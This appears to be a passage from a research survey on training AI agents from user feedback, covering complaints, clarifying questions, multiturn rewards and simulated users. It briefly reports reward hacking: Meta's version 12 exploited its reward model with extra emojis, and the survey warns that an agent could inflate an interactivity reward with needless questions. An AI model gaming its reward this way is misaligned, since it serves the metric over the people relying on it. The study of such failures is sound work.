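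They treat each copy as the joint result of two hidden facts, which divide users into four groups:

| | Would copy an answer she liked | Wouldn't copy it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copies | Doesn't copy |
| Dissatisfied | Doesn't copy | Doesn't copy |

Only the top-left group is visible in the logs. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that an answer satisfies the user and $t$ the estimated probability that she would copy such an answer if she liked it. If she doesn't copy it, the probability that she was satisfied is

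$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

If a user doesn't copy an answer that had a 70% chance of satisfying them, that chance falls to 32% for a factual question where $t$ is 0.8. In a casual conversation where $t$ is 0.05, it falls only to 69%.

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model, one to estimate $p$ and the other to estimate $t$. It calculates how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each group, then uses these probabilities as labels. An uncopied answer with a 32% chance of having satisfied its user counts as 32% good and 68% bad. Training alternates between updating both networks and recalculating the labels.

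The researchers tested this on three datasets of explicit ratings. They hid most of the labels by simulating users who copied only some of the answers they liked, then checked how well the reward models recovered the original ratings. The figures below are $R^2$, the share of variation in the ratings that a model explains:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
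| Best existing alternative | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Older techniques therefore already provided most of the improvement over the naive method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ImplicitRM's score fell to 0.68 when the researchers ignored satisfied users who don't copy, and to 0.65 when they stopped estimating differences in response rates. Language models trained with the ImplicitRM reward model also scored better on three safety tests than those trained with the alternatives.

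Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if its estimated group probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the logs show only how often users copy each kind of answer, which is the product $pt$. If users copy 10% of one kind of answer, it may be that nearly everyone likes those answers but few people copy them, or that few people like them but those who do nearly always copy. The formula fits both cases equally well, so telling them apart requires information from outside the logs, which a small survey could provide.

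The simulated users also copied only answers they liked. Real users sometimes click by mistake, or copy a paragraph to show a colleague what is wrong with it. The researchers name accidental clicks as a problem for later work.

### Turning a complaint into training data

When a user writes a correction such as "You never mention the lease", the developer doesn't have to guess what silence means. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o classify the users' messages. It found that users asked again with some feedback on the previous answer in 26.5% of messages and expressed satisfaction in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn of a conversation, users asked again with feedback in 83% of messages. *DRIFT* uses a smaller set of conversations from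 WildChat, and a model found dissatisfaction in 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%.

Jin and colleagues turn a complaint into a comparison. A language model rewrites the unsatisfactory answer in the light of the complaint, and training treats the rewrite as better than the original. A reward model first discards rewrites that it scores below the originals, and a further filter removes low-quality examples. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs directly:

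$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the rewrite and $y^-$ is the original answer. This is the loss for fitting a reward model to people's choices, except that an answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability.

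The method also gives the model a short description of each user's tastes, which another model writes from her past conversations. For requests that drew no complaint, a second version of the method generates 64 answers and has a reward model choose the best and worst for that user.

Ten people compared the trained models with the original, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 50 conversation turns each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites 72.6% of the time and the one trained on 64 answers 74.0% of the time. Rewriting and filtering could improve a model without users' complaints, so these results don't show how much the complaints contributed. A model trained on answers rewritten without the complaint provides a better comparison. With OpenAI's o3 as judge, that model's answers beat ChatGPT's originals 46.3% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the model trained with complaints and 32.5% for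 the untrained one. The complaints therefore helped, but most of the gain didn't depend on them.

The complaints were originally about ChatGPT's answers. To avoid training on another company's output, Jin and colleagues replaced those answers with ones Llama wrote from the surrounding conversation, so some complaints may not have fitted the new answers.

*DRIFT* needs no reward model. It keeps the answer that displeased the user as the bad example and shows the complaint to the model being trained, which generates a new answer. Nobody checks that the new answer is better. The method then trains with DPO, generates fresh answers with the improved model and repeats. Keeping the bad example fixed helps because when a model generates both answers itself, they tend to become more alike as training continues, which makes the comparison less informative.

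Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. On WildBench, a test of difficult real requests, the smaller model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and the larger one's from 55.1 to as much as 58.4. An older method, which used answers that satisfied users as good examples and the model's own answers as bad ones, lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has a language model compare answers, the smaller model's win rate rose by 9 points, but only by 3 after a correction for answer length. Longer answers therefore probably account for much of the 9-point gain.

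### Learning from the next message word by word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid generating a new answer at all. Imagine that someone asks for a yes or a no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that she had asked for one word. Shown this complaint in advance, the model would still find "YES" likely, but not the words after it. The method uses this change in probability as the advantage of each token:

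$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i^{\text{after}}}{q_i^{\text{before}}},$$

where $q_i^{\text{before}}$ is the model's probability for the $i$-th token, given the conversation and the answer up to that point, and $q_i^{\text{after}}$ is its probability for the same token once the user's next message is added. If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 50% to 10%, its advantage is −1.6, and training makes the word less likely. A word whose probability doubles gets +0.7. Unlike GRPO, the method can discourage some words of an answer and encourage others.

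The approach works only if the model understands the complaint, but it is fairly robust to irrelevant messages. If the user moves on to an arithmetic question, for example, the new message hardly changes the probability of the earlier answer, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildChat that another team had selected because they contained feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 chosen at random:

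| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following checkable instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard questions, mostly mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they required no reward model or labels on the answers. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and lost about 1 on the hard questions. Copying ChatGPT doesn't explain the improvement, because training the same model to imitate ChatGPT's answers in the selected conversations halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9.

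These were ordinary chats. For the briefing, the same method would have to identify which of sixty actions led to the missing lease. If the agent opened document 31 and ignored it, training on the complaint might lower the probability of the finished text or of the next search instead. Nobody has shown that the method would identify the right action.

### How far a correction should reach

Suppose the reader replies: "That budget total is last year's. Use bullet points, please. And can you book me a taxi?" The developer wants the agent to use current totals in every briefing, but other readers may prefer paragraphs, and the taxi request is unrelated to the briefing's quality.

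Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a language model divide such messages into parts and compare each part with the original request. The model labels a demand as a fix if every fully correct answer would have to meet it, and as an optional refinement if a correct answer could do without it. It ignores anything unclear, contradictory or unrelated. One set of added parameters learns the fixes as default behaviour. Another checks whether each new answer still needs an optional refinement.

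Sorting complaints matters because many reflect one user's preferences. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. A model trained on this complaint could wrongly learn to give everyone vegan recipes. They had a model sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as reasons to change the answer for every user. A human reviewer checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

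### Is the feedback too noisy?

In 2025 Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi argued that feedback in conversations helps researchers understand users but is a noisy signal for training. In their experiment, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe it, a large model either revised answers using the user's feedback or wrote new ones without it, and a reward model preferred the new ones. According to *DRIFT*, training on the improved answers helped somewhat on short tasks but little on WildBench. Jin and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained on rewrites, which improved results on their user-based test by 23.4 points with their quality filters but only 2.5 points without them.

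Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judges are at fault. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions and had a model insert a single mistake into each, in four ways. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without a comment explaining how to fix the mistake. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two, repaired 86.3% of them without the comment and 95.6% with it.

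The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Issues fixed without the feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Issues fixed with the feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the corrected answer in decisive cases | 34% | 54% |

The decisive cases are those where only the version written with feedback fixed the problem. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could also call a tie, which counted as a mistake.

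A model that can't find a mistake on its own may also fail to notice when someone has fixed it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions of answers with inserted mistakes. It chose the corrected version in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the same mistake without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. With feedback, a larger share of the improvements were in substance rather than style, but the judge tended to favour changes in style.

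If the briefing's reader complains that the clause is missing, one revision might add it and another might improve the headings. A model judge that hasn't understood document 31 might well rate the second higher. A filter based on such a judge, like the one in Jin and colleagues' method, could discard the corrections that would teach the model something new.

The figures from real conversations are the weakest part of this case. A model decided whether each revision had fixed the issue, and when people checked 63 of its decisions, agreement was poor. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted mistakes. The model's decisions also determined which real cases counted as decisive, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct choices. Real users can also be wrong, in which case a revision that follows their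 advice is worse.

The inserted mistakes give more reliable evidence. With Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of the decisive cases, which is still a poor result. This result supports the claim that complaints contain information a strong judge can miss. It doesn't show whether training can use that information well, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only asked models to revise answers and didn't train them. So Liu, Zhang and Choi may still be right that models trained with existing methods learn little from unfiltered conversations.

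A developer could help settle the dispute by showing both revisions to the person who complained, without saying which one had used her complaint, and asking which she preferred. She would know what she had meant, although she might miss other faults.

### Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used the behaviour of real users to improve a product that lets people chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. All of the results are Meta's own. The aim was to increase engagement, so the system is only a partial guide to training agents that do work for people.

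Meta trained models to predict five reactions to a reply: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write a comment. It used only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up, which were the most reliable, and only to select example replies for the model to imitate. The main reward came from paid annotators' choices between replies, because Meta could control the quality of those choices and found users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

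Meta compared each new model with the current one in a week-long test on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures the amount of use per active user.

The exception, version 12, had looked unusually good beforehand. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. With real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Version 12 also used far more emojis than before. Meta concluded that training had exploited the first reward model, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

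Fresh data also helped. In another test, Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on recent conversations and the other on conversations with older versions of the model. The model trained on recent conversations produced 10.6% more depth.

Engagement would be a poor reward for the briefing agent. If the reader writes back within ten minutes, the briefing probably lacked something she needed. An agent that answered everything at once would therefore get a lower reward than one that made her ask. Meta's tests on users also measured engagement, so they couldn't show whether people were better off. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o versions had a similar weakness.

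### What users have agreed to

Unlike people paid to compare briefings, someone who types a complaint in the middle of a job may not know that they are supplying training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that developers who learn from conversations need to be open about it, obtain consent and set rules for how they use the data. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse and eye movements only after an ethics board had approved the study and participants had consented. These safeguards are especially important for such signals because most people don't know they are giving them.

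Meta filters identifying details out of conversations before annotators or training programs receive them. Filtering would be harder for the briefing, because a complaint about the lease makes sense only alongside the lease, and the other party to the lease never agreed to its use in training. Jin and colleagues' written descriptions of each user's tastes are also a privacy problem, because they are personal profiles even without names. The researchers list personalisation that protects privacy among the things still to be developed.

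Telling people that an agent learns from their messages would also change what they write. Jin and colleagues expect them to give more feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish honest messages from those of users who deliberately steer the model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. Asking for consent brings back the selection problem, since lawyers with confidential files would probably refuse more often than students with homework.

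## How can an agent be trained to help over a whole conversation?

Suppose an agent writes a briefing for tomorrow's meeting, and the reader complains after reading it that it never mentions the lease. The agent might have prevented this by asking at the start whether the meeting was mainly about the budget or the lease. Assistants seldom ask such questions, and the usual way of collecting human judgements probably discourages them from asking.

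### When a question is cheaper than a guess

Suppose the agent can guess what the meeting is about and be right 60% of the time. A wrong guess costs the reader ten minutes, because she has to read the draft, explain the mistake and wait for another. Answering a question costs her one minute. Guessing therefore costs her four minutes on average, and asking costs one. If $p$ is the probability of a right guess, $M$ the cost of a mistake and $Q$ the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

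$$(1-p)\,M > Q.$$

With these times, the agent should ask unless it is at least 90% sure, assuming the answer will settle the matter. A badly chosen question that settles it only a quarter of the time takes an average of $1 + 0.75 \times 4 = 4$ minutes, no better than guessing. A second question is also worth less than the first. If the first answer leaves the agent 95% sure, guessing now loses half a minute on average, less than the minute another question would take.

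Developers usually collect preferences by showing raters the request and two possible replies, in this case a finished draft and a question. A paid rater who isn't going to the meeting can't tell that the draft is about the wrong subject, and the draft looks more helpful than the question. Users' own votes can also mislead, as in the Pell Grant example. The draft saves 60% of users a minute but delays the other 40% by nine minutes, so it could win the vote even though users would lose three minutes on average.

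### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Developers can use examples to teach a model when to ask clarifying questions. *Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples in which the assistant answered clear questions directly, but asked for clarification of vague ones and then used the reply. The model answered more accurately than a baseline that couldn't ask. But a model trained by imitation learns to ask where the assistant in its examples asked, whether or not the question would help it.

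Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters judge one reply at a time. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, they instead score a reply by whether it leads to the answer the user expected. Several simulated users send the same ambiguous question, each with a different answer in mind. For example, one user who asks about football might mean the American game and another soccer. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, and the model then gives a final answer. Each of the seven options is scored by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. Training with DPO then favours the higher-scoring option, favouring the direct answer in a tie.

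The researchers tested this on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the expected answers that it finds:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained by imitation | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then trained on a reward model's scores for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
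| The same, then trained on the answers that follow | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the answers that follow | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ordinary reward model was trained on more than 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Its scores helped Llama 2, made little difference to Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3, while looking one exchange ahead helped all three.

Asking also raised Llama 3's score on the *unambiguous* questions, from 31.2 to 42.9, although these had nothing to clarify. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. However, each simulated user had seen the answer it was supposed to want. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it. A real user who asks who won a match can say which match she means, but she can't hint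 at the winner because she doesn't know who it was.

Models that always ask scored higher partly because F1 doesn't account for the time users spend replying. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask answered 44% of questions directly, but its decisions agreed with people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. A separate classifier agreed with the labels 59.0% of the time, but using it to decide when to ask led to slightly worse final answers. A model may benefit from asking about a question that people find clear, or gain nothing from asking about an ambiguous one because it can't use the reply.

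### CollabLLM: crediting a reply with the conversation that follows

A briefing takes more than one exchange, and its reader cares about her time as well as the result. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating what comes next:

1. The model writes several possible replies to a conversation so far.
2. After each reply, the model and a simulated user with a particular goal continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times.
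3. A scoring function rates each of the three conversations as a whole.
4. The average of the three scores becomes the reward of the reply that began them.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely, using PPO or DPO.

Wu and colleagues call this average the multiturn-aware reward. For a reply $m_j$ at turn $j$, it is

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\right],$$

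where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $t^f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The score of a whole conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(\text{result}, y_g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}(t).$$

Here $S$ compares the final result with a reference solution $y_g$, the second term penalizes the amount of text that the user has to read and write, and $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is a model judge's score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as interactivity. For documents, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, so the penalty is 0.4 for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and 0.2 for one of 2,000. The agent gets no reward for the result when it asks a question about the lease, but it can get credit for a better and shorter conversation afterwards.

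What the model learns also depends on how training uses these scores. DPO uses only which reply scored higher. If a developer makes a separate comparison for each simulated user, 60% of the pairs in the earlier example will teach the model to guess, even though every score covers the whole conversation. PPO also uses the size of the scores, so it would teach the model to ask the question. Zhang, Knox and Choi avoid the problem by pooling the users before choosing the better reply.

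Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks: writing documents, programming and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini played the user. They compared the trained models with the original, called Base, and with Proactive Base, which is the same model with a prompt telling it to ask questions and offer suggestions. The version trained with DPO on fresh conversations did best on most measures:

| | Base | Proactive Base | CollabLLM |
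|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematical answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, programming | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the better baseline, with absolute gains of 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Conversations also became shorter.

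Interactivity improved much more than the results did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged interactivity, was told to give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so the score partly measures the behaviour that training was meant to produce. If the terms of the reward carry equal weight, as in the formula, the rise in interactivity for documents adds about 0.46 to the reward, while the better documents and the shorter conversations add about 0.05 each. This comparison is rough because the test scores may differ from those used in training, but with a reward of this form, an agent could score well by asking questions that barely improve the briefing.

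In one programming example, a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The Base model wrote one that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. CollabLLM first asked how the function should work. A judge that scored only the immediate reply for helpfulness rated the Base model's reply higher, while the multiturn reward was clearly higher for CollabLLM's questions.

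CollabLLM learned to ask for clarification more often, and to some extent at the right times. On a question-answering test it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for Base and 15% for GPT-4o. But it also did so on 28% of clear questions, compared with 10% for Base and 4% for GPT-4o.

### What 201 people made of it

Wu and colleagues then paid 201 workers on Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, chosen at random. Each person had to exchange at least eight turns with the assistant, then rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

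The paper reports that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%. This matches the percentage-point difference between the share of CollabLLM users who rated their document "very good" (56.9%) and the share of Base users who did (39.3%). The average ratings differed much less. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, the project team's blog post, reports gains over the best baseline on each measure of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, on the ten-point scale. If individual ratings varied by about a point, chance would often produce a difference of 0.12 between groups of about 67 people.

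People spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with Base, and 15.6% less than with Proactive Base. The difference from Base was 129 seconds, which implies that a Base session took about 21 minutes. The study required at least eight turns, so people couldn't finish much sooner even if they got a perfect draft at once. It therefore can't show how much time they would save if they could stop at any time.

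Users' comments suggest that the gain came from asking better questions. One person complained that Base just agreed with everything, and another that Proactive Base kept asking the same things. CollabLLM's users liked being asked about things they hadn't considered, although some had to repeat information they had already given. It is easy to tell a model to ask questions, but people in this study took longer with Proactive Base, which had that instruction, than with Base.

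These people judged their own documents immediately after writing them, so their ratings show that they felt helped. CollabLLM's simulated conversations also end before anyone uses the document, whereas the simulations in *RLHS* include the consequences.

### SWEET-RL: a critic with the solution in front of it

Playing out several continuations of the conversation for every reply takes a lot of compute. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a critic, a model that scores each reply as soon as the agent writes it. The critic is given the solution the user has in mind, which is hidden from the agent.

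ColBench has two kinds of task. In one, the agent gets a short description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to learn the details from a simulated colleague, who can see a finished version of the function but explains it only in words. Ten hidden tests then check whether the agent's function is correct. In the other, the agent designs a web page, and the colleague describes how each attempt differs from the intended page.

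Suppose the intended function returns zero for an empty list, and the description doesn't mention this. The conversation alone doesn't show whether a question about empty lists is useful, but a critic that also has the code can rate it as useful before the colleague replies. Having the code therefore makes it easier to assign credit to individual turns.

To train the critic, the researchers took pairs of recorded attempts at the same task, one with a higher final score than the other. They define the advantage of a reply as

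$$A(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)},$$

where $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the reply, $L$ is its length in tokens and $c$ is the hidden solution. The advantage measures how much training the critic has raised the average log-probability of the reply's tokens. Using the Bradley–Terry formula, training raises the total advantage over all the turns of the better attempt and lowers it for the worse one. The agent then writes 16 possible replies at each turn, the critic ranks them, and DPO teaches the agent to prefer replies from the top half to replies from the bottom half. Nobody has to answer the agent during this second stage.

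All the trained versions below started from Llama-3.1-8B. For web pages, the figure is how often the result was closer to the intended page than GPT-4o's was:

| Training | Functions that pass all tests | Web pages closer than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitating its successful attempts | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
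| SWEET-RL, critic without the solution | 31.2% | not given |

With SWEET-RL, the small model matched GPT-4o on programming. Without access to the hidden solution, the critic did worse than DPO on whole conversations, so that access seems to account for SWEET-RL's advantage. Conversation itself also helped a lot, since the untrained model succeeded only 6.9% of the time when it had to write the function immediately.

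With only 3,000 recorded attempts, SWEET-RL did worse than ordinary DPO because its critic needs a lot of data. Giving an untrained model the solution and asking it to judge helped less than using the trained critic, because the length and format of a reply easily swayed the untrained model's judgments.

Most importantly, this training requires somebody to have the solution already. ColBench's simulated colleague has access to the finished code, while a real one often has only a rough idea of it, as Zhou, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The person with the briefing can't supply a perfect version in advance, but she could write down what she already knows and what she wants from the meeting. The critic could then use those notes to assess which questions were worth asking.

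### When person and agent can both act at any time

In all these experiments the two sides take turns, whereas real colleagues interrupt, work in parallel and correct each other's drafts. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a shared workspace where a person and an agent can both edit, run tools and send messages at any time. They tested existing models there and didn't train new ones.

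Ninety-nine people completed 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o, in which they planned trips, wrote the related-work section of a research paper or analysed tables of data. Users preferred the joint result to an agent's solo result in 86% of travel sessions, 66% of related-work sessions and 74% of data-analysis sessions. With 50 sessions per task, the 95% interval for related work runs from 53% to 79%. The joint result also contained the person's own knowledge and edits, and people may favour work they helped produce.

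Between 21% and 32% of people's actions were direct changes to the work rather than messages. They intervened most on related-work tasks, where they often had firm views on how to organise the papers and had to guide the agent step by step. They rated collaboration on these tasks 3.06 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for data analysis.

The agents often collaborated poorly. Communication failed in 65% of the sessions, for example because an agent worked without telling anyone or summarized its work incorrectly. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, perhaps by treating each message as a new task or repeating a question.

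Turn-taking was part of the difficulty. Twenty professionals for each of two tasks tried the same agent with and without enforced turns, and 70% preferred to work without them. Satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 for travel and to 4.25 for data analysis. So a developer can improve a collaboration without training the agent, by changing when each side may act.

Shao and colleagues repeated the tasks with simulated users and a limit of 30 steps. Working with a simulated user often improved the finished plans, but these teams failed to finish more often than agents working alone. With GPT-4o, the average quality of finished travel plans was 0.59 for the agent alone and 0.67 for the team, while the share of plans finished fell from 87% to 74%. If unfinished plans count as zero, the team scored slightly lower than the agent alone with GPT-4o (0.49 against 0.52), but higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet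 (0.64 against 0.57).

Real people made sure that every task got finished. The agents made similar kinds of mistakes with real and simulated people, and the frequencies of the error types had a rank correlation of 0.80. But problems with the workspace's tools and limits appeared in 28% of real sessions and 13% of simulated ones. Simulation predicted what might go wrong well, but was less reliable for predicting how often it would happen or whether the team would recover.

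### Do simulated users behave like people?

CollabLLM and SWEET-RL both trained their agents entirely with simulated users. If simulated users behave differently from people, an agent may learn to help them rather than real users.

The largest comparison comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop and a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, on the same 165 tasks with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-4o's messages, for instance, differed from people's in these ways:

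| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely blamed the agent when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It appeared to perform better with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people.

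The researchers combined the agent's success rates, the customers' ratings and four aspects of behaviour into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and more capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. Simulated customers also gave inflated ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

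Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that whether simulated users understate or overstate an agent's success depends on the task. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0% of Americans. The researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, so more runs would probably have produced some successes on tasks that had none. The small number of runs can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

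The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Over all the shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent itself also succeeded less often with the second group, at 39.4% compared with 50.6% for the first.

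These errors can teach an agent to ask too few questions or too many. A simulated user who volunteers everything makes the agent's guesses more likely to be right, and one who forgives mistakes makes wrong guesses less harmful, so the agent has less reason to ask. But a simulated user also answers a fifth question as patiently as the first, which makes questions seem less of a burden than they are to real people. In the terms of the earlier rule, simulation can raise $p$, lower $M$ and lower $Q$ at once.

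People played assigned roles in both studies, and customer service is a narrow field, so the size of the gap may differ for work such as the briefing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a more direct test, which trains an assistant with simulated users and then gives it to people. An assistant trained with a role-playing language model earned higher rewards from that simulator, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, give or take 4.2 points, as one would expect if training had achieved nothing. This result and the small differences in ratings in CollabLLM's study suggest that much of what an assistant gains in simulation may disappear when it works with people.

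### Making simulated users more realistic

The easiest way to make simulated users more realistic is to write a better prompt. Wu and colleagues told theirs to be vague at first, save effort and make occasional mistakes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with a prompt based on their own findings. Some of its habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with real people. This was one small trial, so prompting may still work, but correcting one habit can evidently disturb others.

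It seems more promising to give the simulator a profile of a particular user, including her background and writing style. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested this against 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. The best simulators' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. That is useful for comparing assistants, but the ratings can all be too high even when their order is nearly right.

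Another approach is to train a model specifically to play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) does this because ordinary assistants have learned to write complete, tidy messages, which most people don't. GPT-4o's score on programming and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when this model played the user. Naous and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that assistants struggle with realistic users.

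A simulated user can also be difficult in an unrealistic way. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested the same simulator on τ-bench, it scored 62.0 on their index, lower than many models that had only been prompted. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user. They attribute the agent's low success with specialised simulators to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. The two studies used different kinds of task, so the simulator may be more lifelike when discussing code than when playing an airline passenger.

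Newer work trains simulators on a wider range of behaviour. *MIMESIS* (2026) rewards a simulator for showing 13 kinds of realistic behaviour at suitable points in a conversation. This raised its score on τ-USI, a measure of likeness to real users, from 73.9 to 80.2, and improved its scores on two other measures by less. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also takes the reward from the simulator rather than a separate judge. Assistants trained this way met more checklist items on difficult requests and needed less computation to train. These measures don't show whether real people would find the assistants more helpful.

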